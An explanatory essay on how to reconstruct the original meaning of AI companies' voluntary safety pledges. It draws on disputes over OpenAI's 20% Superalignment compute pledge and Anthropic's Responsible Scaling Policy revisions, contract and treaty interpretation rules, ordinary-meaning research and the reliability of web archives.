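# Reconstructing the Original Meaning of an AI Safety Pledge

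## AI safety pledges and how their meaning comes into dispute

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a new research team, Superalignment, that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company wrote in the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". (Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run AI models.) Ten months later OpenAI dissolved the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it had never received anything close to that share. In August 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that "last july" the company had committed at least 20 percent of its computing resources "to safety efforts across the entire company". Critics thought the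 2023 announcement had promised the compute to the Superalignment team, while OpenAI held that it had promised the compute to safety work in general.

### What counts as a pledge

An AI safety pledge is a public statement by an AI developer that it will do, or refrain from doing, something for safety that no law required at the time. Plans, hopes and forecasts are not pledges, though they often appear beside them. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' commitments, urges developers to keep explanations of their plans distinct from binding commitments. OpenAI's announcement mixed the two on one page. The company was "dedicating" compute, had a "goal" of solving the core technical problems in four years, "expected" many teams to contribute and "planned" to share the results. Only the first is plainly a pledge, and a reader who treats the other three as pledges will mistake missed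 goals, wrong forecasts and changed plans for broken promises.

A blog post is the most casual form of pledge. Pledges also appear in safety frameworks, in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards those capabilities trigger. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. Governments have brokered joint pledges for several companies to sign. A company can also make a pledge orally, to a minister or in a summit session. The public learns of an oral pledge only if somebody reports it, and that report may be the only record outsiders have.

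Three government initiatives recur in these disputes. In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted eight voluntary commitments on matters from safety testing to watermarks. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended these commitments to last until regulation covered much the same issues. In November 2023, the British government held the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where political leaders and AI companies discussed testing new models before and after release. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, which included a promise to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

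The Seoul text turned safety frameworks from a practice at a few laboratories into something like an industry norm. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies that had published a framework. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists six signatories that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

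### Breaking, amending, dropping and reinterpreting

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. Axios covered the finding in July 2026 in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. "Retreat" fairly describes the general direction, but it groups together changes that warrant different criticisms.

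- A developer breaks a pledge when it acts against words that still stand. Elon Musk's company xAI set itself a deadline of May 10, 2025 for a final safety framework and missed it, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported.
- An amendment is an open change to the text. Version 3.3 of the RSP took effect on May 26, 2026, and Anthropic posted it with a redline, a document that marks every deletion and addition.
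- Dropping a pledge means withdrawing it altogether: in February 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause" when a model's abilities outran its safeguards, according to Firstpost.
- A reinterpretation is a later claim that the original words meant something other than what others had taken them to mean. Altman's post of August 2024 is one.

An amendment doesn't change what the old text meant, so readers can still judge Anthropic's 2024 conduct by its 2024 policy, whatever the company has written since. A reinterpretation, however, changes the standard for past conduct. Calling a claim a reinterpretation doesn't settle whether it is correct. Readers can misread a pledge, journalists can oversimplify it, and a developer that says "we never meant that" is sometimes telling the truth.

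The categories can overlap in a single event, and Anthropic's change of February 2026 is the best example. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 amended the policy and dropped that pledge. Anthropic (2026) released it publicly and gave its reasons. Yet the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe the company broke its commitments.

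Whether they are right depends on what Anthropic promised in 2023. A promise to pause gives much less assurance if the company may delete it before the pause falls due. GovAI notes that the first RSP also contained a commitment to update the policy regularly. Someone has to explain how the two commitments fit together, and the 2026 text cannot settle that question.

Anthropic left a record of its changes, but Stelling and colleagues found other revisions in which companies weakened commitments or made them less specific without logging the changes or giving a justification. They argue that outsiders cannot easily tell whether such revisions are legitimate adaptations or a lowering of standards. The Seoul signatories had foreseen this problem. They reserved the right to change their approaches but promised to explain the changes and the reasons for them publicly.

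### Why pledges are easy to reinterpret

Developers rarely define their terms. The Seoul signatories defined "frontier AI" and "home governments", but not what it means to deploy a model, though several of their promises depend on it. By August 2025, British lawmakers were asking Google to define deployment as the moment when a model becomes publicly accessible, in a dispute over a late safety report, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI had never settled how to calculate the 20 percent. In the safety frameworks, Stelling and colleagues found phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to steps as serious as pausing development. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a coordinated pause, but the Future of Life Institute pointed out that their proposals did not specify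 what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

Sometimes a commitment is defined, but the publicity describes it more broadly. Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the White House announced help for users to "know when content is AI generated", while the detailed commitment covers only audio and visual material. Anyone who quotes the announcement will therefore wrongly suggest that the companies made a promise about text.

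A second weakness is the lack of a named recipient. The counterparty to a contract knows what was offered and has reason to object if the other side later describes the deal differently. OpenAI addressed its 2023 announcement to nobody in particular, and the announcement was partly a job advertisement that ended with an invitation to apply. The promise might have been to the new team, to the researchers OpenAI hoped to recruit, or to the public, and each would have had its own idea of what OpenAI owed. Where governments did act as recipients, they have since changed. The White House commitments are now on the Biden administration's archived website, and the British government's Bletchley documents carry a notice that they date from Rishi Sunak's time in office. Fortune (2023) also observed that the White House commitments did not specify who would hold the companies accountable.

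Contract disputes can also go to court, where a judge decides what a clause means and the loser must accept the decision. No judge does this for a voluntary pledge unless a lawsuit happens to depend on it, so the developer interprets a pledge that it also wrote and is supposed to carry out. Each side can keep its own interpretation for years without consequence. This has begun to change for safety frameworks, since California and the European Union have written them into law, though Stelling and colleagues caution that what would count as a violation in California remains legally unclear.

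Staff turnover also makes a pledge's original meaning harder to establish. *Introducing Superalignment* lists two authors, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who were also to lead the team. Both resigned in May 2024. Fortune (2024) named eight more departures among OpenAI's safety researchers that summer, including a cofounder, John Schulman. So when American senators wrote to OpenAI in July 2024 to ask about the 20 percent, both authors had left, and the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered instead. Kwon may well have known exactly what the company had intended a year earlier, but outsiders had no way to tell whether his answer was based on that knowledge or on a convenient reconstruction.

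### What each side stands to lose

A critic who misreads a pledge can accuse a developer of breaking a promise it never made. In 2024 a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, cited Sunak's announcement that governments and leading laboratories would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". It reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share their models with the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), the government's new testing body, before deployment. In the published statement of the Bletchley session, no company commits to giving that institute a model. If the companies agreed to nothing firmer at the session, the charge was false as stated, even if their conduct was disappointing. False charges give companies an easy answer to the next accusation and a reason to promise less in future.

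The opposite error lets a developer deny a promise it made. Suppose OpenAI's original words did reserve the compute for the problem of aligning superintelligent systems. Altman's wider description would then allow the company to count ordinary safety work on current products toward the total. Critics can unintentionally make this easier. Five U.S. senators (2024) asked whether OpenAI would honor its commitment to give 20 percent "of its computing resources to research on AI safety". Their paraphrase omitted the limit to compute "secured to date", which made the pledge look bigger than it was, and the mention of superintelligence, which made it vaguer. OpenAI could answer yes to the senators without saying whether it would keep its original pledge.

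### The evidence

Five kinds of evidence help establish what a pledge meant. Archived texts come first, because people need to agree on the wording before they can usefully argue about its meaning. A capture (a dated copy of a web page held by an archive) or a version history shows the wording on a given day. Anthropic lists past versions of the RSP on its own site, and METR's *Published company policies* keeps a separate list, so readers can check the sequence without relying on the company. Dates matter even for a list of names. The copy of the Seoul commitments that the policy archive AGORA collected in September 2024, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has the original sixteen signatories, and the British government added more to the official page the following February. An archived text cannot show which of two senses an ambiguous phrase was meant to have.

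A launch-time explanation can sometimes clarify a pledge's original meaning. It is what a developer or its staff said about the pledge when they announced it or in the weeks after, before there was a dispute that might slant their account. The day after OpenAI's announcement, AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) quoted a post in which Leike remarked that "20% of compute is not a small amount". The remark is good evidence that Leike, one of the pledge's authors, thought the amount substantial, but it is not evidence of which teams could use the compute.

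Former employees can report how people inside the company understood the words and what managers told them. They usually speak later, often after a falling-out, and sometimes anonymously, as Kahn's sources did because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. Drafting records (the drafts, emails, minutes and notes made while writing a pledge) are free of hindsight and can show which wordings the drafters considered and rejected, but outsiders rarely see them.

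The last kind is the government readout, an official summary of what was said or agreed at a meeting, written by one of the parties. A readout shows how a government understood a promise, and for an oral undertaking it may be the only record. But governments want their summits to look successful, so a readout may overstate what was agreed. In *Safety Testing* (2023), the formal statement from Bletchley, the UK government wrote that leaders and companies "recognised the importance" of collaborating on testing. In its press release of the same day, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, it wrote that they had "agreed a ground-breaking plan".

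## What "original meaning" can refer to

Two people can agree on a pledge's exact wording and date and still be looking for different things when they ask what it meant. Lawyers have the same difficulty. *Legal Interpretation*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats what an interpreter hopes to find as a more basic issue than the choice of method. Fallon (2015), in *The Meaning of Legal "Meaning"*, counted six things that judges and scholars call the meaning of a law, from the literal sense of its words to the sense that earlier interpreters gave it. A reconstruction of an AI safety pledge can aim at what the words meant to a competent reader at the time, what the authors intended, or what the audience they hoped to reassure took from it.

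### One pledge, three meanings

Suppose a developer called Larkfield writes on its blog, "Independent experts will test every new model before we release it." A week earlier, the chair of a parliamentary committee proposed a law that would require companies to submit their models to the government's testing institute. Larkfield hopes its sentence will make the law look unnecessary.

A reader who followed AI and knew how the industry was using these words would take Larkfield to be promising tests by people who do not depend on the company. Lawyers call this the original public meaning, which *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (Tobia, 2020) defines as what a text would have communicated to people at the time. The two employees who wrote the sentence meant only that Larkfield would keep paying a consulting firm to look for faults in its models under a confidentiality agreement. The committee chair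 assumed that "independent experts" meant the government institute, and withdrew the bill.

Each of these is a reading, meaning a specific interpretation of the words, stated so that conduct can be checked against it. If only the consultants test the next model, Larkfield has done what the pledge's drafters intended but has broken the pledge as an outsider would understand it. If an unpaid university group does the testing, the outsider would have no complaint, but the committee chair still would.

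| Aim of the reconstruction | Reading of Larkfield's sentence | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| What a competent reader understood | People who do not depend on Larkfield test each model before release | The archived text, other developers' use of the same words that year, launch-time explanations, press reports from the launch |
| What the authors intended | The consulting firm keeps checking the models | Drafts and emails, former employees' accounts, the authors' own launch-time explanations |
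| What the audience took from it | The government institute tests each model | Government readouts, letters and speeches, anything the audience did because of the pledge, such as dropping a bill |

A public explanation from the time of launch bears on more than one of these aims, because it shows what an author thought and also guides how readers take the words. A private email in which an author wrote "by independent I mean our consultants" would settle what that author intended, but it would not change the public meaning, since no reader could have seen it.

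Fallon argues that facts about language cannot determine which kind of meaning is correct, and that the choice is partly a judgment about what the law should do. With pledges, the choice depends largely on the complaint. Anyone who accuses Larkfield of lying needs to know what the pledge's authors intended, because a company that sincerely meant to promise less did not lie. Anyone who wants to hold Larkfield to its published words needs to know how a competent reader would understand them. The committee chair complains of having given up a bill for something that never came, and judging that complaint requires knowing what the chair understood the pledge to mean.

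But an audience can misunderstand a promise through no fault of the promisor. Under an old legal rule, which the Texas Commission of Appeals quoted in 1880, a promisor whose words can fairly be read in several ways must keep the promise in the sense he believed the other side had understood. If Larkfield's lobbyist had thanked the chair for accepting tests by the institute, the company could not later claim that tests by its consultants were enough. But the rule would not help the chair if nobody at Larkfield knew how the chair understood the pledge.

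### Ambiguity, vagueness and silence

Ambiguous wording has two or more distinct readings. Fallon discusses a 1993 Supreme Court case in which a man had tried to trade a gun for drugs, and the statute punished anyone who "uses" a firearm in a drug crime. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought the word meant using the gun as a weapon. He pointed out that someone who asks "Do you use a cane?" wants to know whether you walk with one, not whether you have an antique cane on display in your hall. Larkfield's word "release" is similarly ambiguous. It could mean opening the model to the public or giving it to anyone outside the company, including forty business customers in a private trial. A single clear statement from the time may be enough to resolve an ambiguity, since there are few possible readings.

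Wording is vague when it is unclear exactly what it covers. A model that Larkfield trains from scratch is plainly "new", and last year's model with a redesigned menu plainly isn't, but a partly retrained version of last year's model could go either way. More evidence about the authors will rarely settle such cases, because they probably never had an exact boundary in mind. Even so, a developer that skips the tests on a model it trained from scratch has clearly broken the pledge.

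A different problem is that Larkfield wrote nothing about what happens if the experts find that a model is dangerous. The drafters may have agreed that the company would delay the release and left this out to keep the sentence short, in which case an email might reveal their intention. But perhaps nobody raised the question, or two executives disagreed about it and settled on a sentence that both could accept. Then the pledge has no original meaning on that point, and whatever Larkfield's staff offer later, however honestly, is a new decision about what it should require. Similarly, if OpenAI never settled how to calculate its 20 percent, as one of Kahn's sources said, there is no original formula to find.

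Even when a pledge leaves a detail unstated, some readings can be ruled out. Larkfield set no minimum time for the tests, but its pledge cannot sensibly be read to allow giving experts a model one minute before its release, because they could not test anything in that time.

Lawyers distinguish interpretation, in which a judge works out what the parties to a contract agreed, from construction, in which the judge supplies what they left out. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) tested scholars' long-held assumption that the rest of a contract gives little evidence about a missing term. The study hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked readers to predict it. Laypeople were right about half the time, twice the rate of chance. Experienced lawyers were right 59 percent of the time and language models 88 percent.

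So a text can carry a good deal of evidence about a point it does not mention, and a reader should not give up too early because the pledge is silent. But the experiment cannot show that every omitted point has an answer, because the parties had negotiated and signed each of the hidden terms, so there was always a term to recover. Arbel and Hoffman make an exception for parties who deliberately disagreed. They also estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work. When the parties had made unusual choices, the models' accuracy fell to around 60 percent. AI safety pledges are few and recent, so a reader has much less of a pattern to go on.

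Agreement among language models does not show that an answer exists either. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Where the regulations left a point of grading open, the examiners split two to one between coherent readings, while 22 of the models graded in or near the majority's range. The models' grades alone would have made the point look nearly settled.

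### Rules from contracts and treaties

Courts have had to decide how much evidence from outside a document should count toward its meaning, and some of their rules carry over to pledges.

In contract law, judges generally apply an objective test, asking what a party's words and conduct would have conveyed to a reasonable person on the other side. American law students often learn this test from *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a case included in Open Casebook's *When are the parties bound (and when are they not bound)?* During an evening of drinking, Zehmer signed a note agreeing to sell Lucy his Virginia farm. He later testified that he had been drunk and joking. Virginia's highest court enforced the sale in 1954 because Lucy had good reason to take the offer seriously. A developer that says "we never meant that" is in Zehmer's position. It may be telling the truth about its intention, but that does not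 change what a reasonable reader would have understood. Tobia cites an American ruling that allows one exception, in which a special meaning prevails if both parties intended it.

The parol evidence rule restricts what the parties may bring in from outside a written contract. American states apply it differently, and Silverstein (2020), in *Contract Interpretation and the Parol Evidence Rule*, found that the law of interpretation is inconsistent within essentially every state. Under the version in the Massachusetts *Guide to Evidence* (2026), parties who have deliberately put their whole agreement into a final document generally cannot use earlier or simultaneous statements to add to it or contradict it. Fraud, duress and mutual mistake are exceptions, and so is ambiguity. If the judge finds that a term can reasonably bear more than one meaning, the parties may use their negotiations, the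 customs of their trade and the way they carried out the contract to clarify the term, but not to rewrite the deal.

Under the Massachusetts rule, a disagreement between the parties does not by itself make a term ambiguous. An ambiguity can also be latent, appearing only when someone applies seemingly clear words to the facts. Larkfield's "release", for example, seems clear until it is applied to the forty business customers. For pledges, this suggests that anyone who alleges ambiguity should spell out both readings and show that the words can bear each of them. Outside evidence can then help to choose between those readings, but it cannot add a promise that the words do not contain.

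Treaties resemble joint pledges like the Seoul commitments more closely than contracts do, since governments negotiate the text and often no court can compel a state to accept one reading. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) ranks the evidence of a treaty's meaning. Article 31 starts from the ordinary meaning of the terms in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the preamble, the annexes, and related agreements that all the parties made when they concluded the treaty. Interpreters also take account of the parties' later agreements about the treaty's meaning, and of later practice that establishes such an agreement. Article 32 makes preparatory work, such as drafts and negotiating records, secondary evidence. Interpreters may use it to confirm the meaning reached under Article 31, or to determine the meaning when the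 Article 31 evidence leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result.

Later practice counts under Article 31 only if it shows that the parties agree, and a developer's own conduct under a pledge cannot show that. If Larkfield quietly stops using outside experts, that is not evidence that the pledge never required them.

All of these rules depend on conditions that a pledge often doesn't meet. The parol evidence rule protects a document that both sides chose as the complete record of their deal. A developer may publish a blog post, explain it in an interview and shorten it for social media on the same day, without declaring any version final. An interpreter then has no good reason to exclude the interview as outside the agreement. The objective test requires a judge to imagine another party's position, so if a pledge names no recipient, the interpreter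 has to choose one. Pledges also rarely come before a judge, so nobody enforces the requirement to show ambiguity before bringing in outside evidence.

### How ordinary readers construe wording

The objective test and Article 31 both rely on the ordinary meaning of words, which judges tend to determine by intuition or with a dictionary. Some now search a corpus, a large collection of texts, to see how people use a word. Tobia ran experiments to test whether dictionaries and corpora match readers' judgments.

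The experiments build on a standard legal puzzle about a rule that bans vehicles from a park. In one of them, 96 American judges, 232 law students and 201 members of the public sorted 25 things, from a bus to a pair of crutches, into vehicles and non-vehicles. Tobia randomly assigned each person to use their own understanding of the word, a dictionary definition, or corpus data, which consisted of the words that most often appear near "vehicle" in news texts, with sample sentences. For the dictionary and corpus groups, Tobia replaced "vehicle" with an invented word so that people had to rely on the material they were given.

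Judges, students and the public gave similar answers when they used their own understanding of "vehicle". Nearly all said a bus is a vehicle, and about half said a canoe is. Tobia infers that there may be no clear fact about whether "vehicle" covers canoes, and that legal training does not create one. An even split among competent readers is very strong evidence that a word is vague.

People with corpus data accepted fewer things as vehicles than the unaided group did, and people with a dictionary definition accepted more. Among judges with corpus data, only 68 percent accepted a bus, which every unaided judge had accepted, and about four in five rejected an airplane. Most judges who used the dictionary definition, "a means of carrying or transporting something", accepted a baby carrier worn on the shoulder. Another experiment, with 2,835 people and ten words including "weapon" and "labor",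 also found large gaps. Tobia estimates that someone who relied on a definition or corpus data alone would typically be wrong in 20 to 35 percent of cases. Dictionary users would be wrong in about half of cases under the strictest standard, which counted something as within the ordinary meaning only if 90 percent of unaided readers accepted it.

In a dispute over a pledge, a dictionary entry for "deploy" tends to favor whoever wants the word to cover more, while a count of common uses favors whoever wants it to cover only typical cases. Tobia, Egbert and Lee (2023), in *Triangulating Ordinary Meaning*, proposed adding corpora and surveys to the traditional tools, so that no single tool decides the meaning.

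A language model might be a cheap substitute for a survey, and Kevin Newsom, a federal judge, used ChatGPT to test the meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance case. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) objects that such a question assumes one correct answer exists, which an even split over canoes calls into doubt.

The experimental evidence on models is mixed. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) put 138 insurance scenarios to 15 models and compared their answers with those of more than 1,300 people. Each question was phrased in nine ways that should have made no difference, for instance by swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes". Only nine of the 2,070 model-scenario pairs produced the same judgment under all nine phrasings. GPT-4, the best performer, could predict the human majority 83 percent of the time, while a program that always answered "covered" would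 have scored 61 percent. However, the result is a poor guide to current systems, because 12 of the 15 models were small, with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) or fewer, and all except GPT-4 were deliberately chosen for having little training beyond the basic stages.

Kruse (2025), in *The Ordinary Meaning Bot*, got a much closer match by a different method. Kruse had GPT-4o predict how small groups of survey participants, each with a demographic profile, would classify Tobia's 25 things. Kruse found no statistically significant difference between the predictions and the human answers (p = 0.915), but this doesn't show that there is none. Kruse also treats all 2,835 of Tobia's participants as having judged vehicles, but Tobia divided them among ten words and four conditions, with roughly 70 people for each combination. GPT-4o may also have been trained on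 Tobia's published results. Kruse doubts that this explains the match, because an earlier method that asked a model more directly for the published averages did worse.

Kruse limits the claim to current, everyday language, but "compute" and "frontier model" are specialist terms, and a pledge from 2023 should be read according to 2023 usage. A model trained after a dispute broke out may also have learned both sides' arguments, and survey respondents today may have followed the same news. A researcher could reduce the problem by removing the company's name from the pledge or by using a model whose training data ended before the dispute began.

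## Establishing which text stood on a given date

To interpret a 2023 pledge by 2023 usage, a reader needs the 2023 text, and a link cited at the time may no longer lead to it. In the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic gave an address for "the most recent version", so the link now leads to a much later policy. Third-party records can also mislead. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* lists the policy as "Proposed 2023-09-19" and "Enacted 2024-10-15". A reader relying on those dates would conclude that the 2023 text never took effect, but Anthropic marked it as effective on September 19, 2023.

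A short example of a good text history comes from a contract, not a pledge. For years, Microsoft was to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, put the public texts about this clause in order:

- OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI published the Charter in April 2018, and Willison dated the current wording to "at least" March 11, 2019, the date of an archived copy.
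- In July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner.
- In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies' undisclosed 2023 agreement defined AGI by profit, at about $100 billion.
- In October 2025, the companies announced that an independent panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.
- In February 2026, they said that the definition and the process had not changed.
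- On April 27, 2026, they announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

Willison took the last phrase to mean that the clause was no longer in effect. He presented this as his own inference, and The Verge made the same one. Readers who disagree can check the quoted words, but only the Charter's wording comes from an archived copy. The other OpenAI texts are posts on the company's own site, which it could have edited since, and the profit figure comes from a press report about a contract that outsiders had not seen. Willison's list therefore records what the companies announced, and the contract itself may have been different.

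### Dating a change

The same method works for a pledge, with a few more precautions.

1. Find the earliest capture. It proves that the words were online by that date, though the company may have posted them earlier. The company's own list of versions is a good place to start, but a saved list goes out of date. A copy of Anthropic's version history from May 26, 2026 ends at version 3.3, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8.
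2. Bracket each change between two captures. If Larkfield, the imaginary developer, promised to test "every new model" in a capture from March 3 and "every major model" in one from April 19, it changed the wording somewhere between those dates. Captures from a second archive may narrow the gap.
3. Save the PDF as well as the web page. Companies often put the binding text in one and a summary in the other, and can replace either without touching its address. Anthropic's server has held version 2.1 of the RSP at two addresses. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, will show whether two such files are identical.
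4. Compare the versions in full, including footnotes and appendices. The post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024) accused Anthropic of misdescribing one of its own danger thresholds. In the main text of the 2023 policy, the threshold was a 50 percent success rate on tasks listed in an appendix, but in the appendix Anthropic called those tasks "examples" and "placeholders". After a commenter pointed this out, the critic withdrew the accusation.
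5. Read the changelog against the redline. A changelog contains only the changes that a company chose to describe. If the company hasn't published a redline, anyone with both versions can make one. Such a comparison shows that in version 2.1 Anthropic corrected the name of a report that goes to its board, without an entry in the changelog. The correction was harmless, but it shows that a change can be missing from the log.
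6. Record what cannot be dated. The effective date printed on a policy is the company's own statement, and the company may have uploaded the file earlier or later. If no capture exists from the period, the history should have a gap there.

### How web archives work and fail

A web archive uses a crawler, a program that visits pages and stores the files it receives along with the time of the visit. This stored record is called a capture. When someone opens a capture, the archive reassembles the page from those files. The largest public archive is the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which also lets anyone request a capture. The best time to request one is the day a developer announces a pledge.

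Many pages have no capture from the relevant date, because no crawler visited or the site blocked crawlers. Site owners can also ask the Internet Archive to exclude their pages, which hides captures it has already made. So a missing capture is not evidence that a company never published a page.

A capture's date can also mislead, because it applies only to the main file. The archive may have saved the page's images, style sheets and scripts days or months earlier or later. Ainsworth, Nelson and Van de Sompel (2015), in *Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented*, found that at most about a fifth of the pages they rebuilt from a single archive were complete and made of parts that had existed together. This matters little if the pledge is in the main file. But many sites use scripts to load their text after the page opens, and a crawler may save only an empty frame. Sometimes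 an old script fetches current material from the live web and displays it in the archived page. A researcher should therefore check that the pledge appears in the saved source code, and look up the capture times of the other parts, which the Wayback Machine lists.

Lerner, Kohno and Roesner (2017) showed in *Rewriting History* that an attacker could exploit this reassembly to change what a reader saw in the Wayback Machine without breaking into the archive. If an old page called for a script from another company's site, and the archive had never saved that script, whoever controlled that site's address could publish a new script there and have the archive save it. The archive would then load the new script into the old page, where it could rewrite the text on the screen. The attack didn't change the stored main file, which is another reason to consult that file directly.

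Before an American federal court admits a capture, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering it to produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is what the party claims. In *United States v. Gasperini* (2018), an appeals court approved the use of captures after an Internet Archive employee had explained how the archive works and compared the exhibits with its records. In *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring* (2022), an appeals court ruled that the trial judge had been wrong to accept an archived copy of an online auction's terms without a witness, because a private archive is not a source whose accuracy is beyond reasonable question. Readers of a pledge need not meet a court's standard, but if a dispute depends on one capture, they should look for another in a second archive or a copy that somebody saved at the time.

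Independent copies have become more important since 2025. That August, Reddit began limiting the Wayback Machine to Reddit's home page, saying that AI companies were taking its content from the archive. In October, Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, reported that captures of 100 news sites' home pages had fallen by 87 percent after mid-May. The Internet Archive blamed a breakdown in some of its archiving projects. Several news publishers have also restricted the Internet Archive's crawlers because they fear AI scraping, so the interviews and launch coverage that help to explain a pledge may not be archived. More seriously, Wikipedia's editors decided in February 2026 to stop using archive.today, a smaller service, partly because of evidence that its operators had altered archived pages.

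### Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4

Most of the RSP's history can be found in Anthropic's own PDFs. In the 2023 version, Anthropic set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. It classed its models at the time as ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate autonomously. Anthropic described ASL-3 in detail but thought it too early to do the same for ASL-4, which it committed to defining later. It worded this commitment in four different ways.

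| Place in the 2023 policy | What Anthropic would define | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Framework section | "ASL-4" | By the time it reached ASL-3 |
| List of initial commitments | ASL-4 evaluations | Before it first trained ASL-3 models |
| Table of safety levels | ASL-4 capabilities and warning-sign evaluations | Before it trained ASL-3 models |
| Containment measures for ASL-3 | ASL-4 capabilities and protocols for warning-sign evaluations | Before it first trained ASL-3 models |

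Warning-sign evaluations are tests that a model should trigger slightly before it becomes dangerous enough for the next level. Anthropic also explained that the deadline "before we first train ASL-3 models" meant before it continued training a model that had triggered the ASL-3 evaluations.

Anthropic openly replaced the whole document on October 15, 2024, calling the new version "significantly updated" in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. All four passages were gone. In the new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic promised instead to add capability thresholds for ASL-4, meaning the abilities that would make ASL-4 safeguards necessary, and to test any model that needed ASL-3 safeguards against those thresholds before deploying it. The deadline had moved from training to deployment, and Anthropic no longer promised to define the evaluations in advance.

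In the changelog, Anthropic explained that it had stopped relying on prespecified evaluations because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It did not list the end of the ASL-4 undertaking. The changelog covered what Anthropic considered "the most notable changes", although in the same document the company promised to record "any differences from the prior draft". *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* compared old and new passages side by side and objected to several differences, but it did not mention the end of the ASL-4 undertaking either.

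Version 2.1 followed on March 31, 2025. Anthropic disclosed in the last changelog entry, at the end of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) PDF, that it had "decided not to maintain" a commitment to define the next level's evaluations by the time it developed models at the current level. Its stated reason was that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels. From then on, it would reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Someone with only the changelog would date the removal to March 2025, more than five months after the wording had disappeared.

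On its version history page, Anthropic described the March changes as "minor updates". It reported the new commitment to reconsider the thresholds but left out the removal of the earlier commitment, which the PDF disclosed.

### The May 2025 dispute

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. The same day, the AI newsletter Obsolete reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had not publicly defined ASL-4, despite its 2023 promise. An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

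After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete updated the article with this response, but pointed out that the 2023 commitment had also covered warning-sign evaluations. It also clarified that the version history page did not explicitly flag the change, but that a redline PDF linked there discussed it.

Obsolete did not specify which redline it meant. In May 2026, Anthropic linked redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0 or 2.1, the two versions in which it changed the ASL-4 undertaking. Obsolete therefore probably meant the redline for version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, 2025 and amended a footnote. If so, the explanation was there because Anthropic had carried over the March changelog, and a reader looking only at the marked changes could easily have missed it. A capture of the version history page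 from the day of the article might confirm this.

The spokesperson's word "outdated" is accurate, but it does not establish what Anthropic had promised in 2023. Treating the levels as sets of safeguards was also not entirely new in October 2024. Anthropic had already written in a footnote to the first policy that "ASL-N" referred primarily to a set of safety measures.

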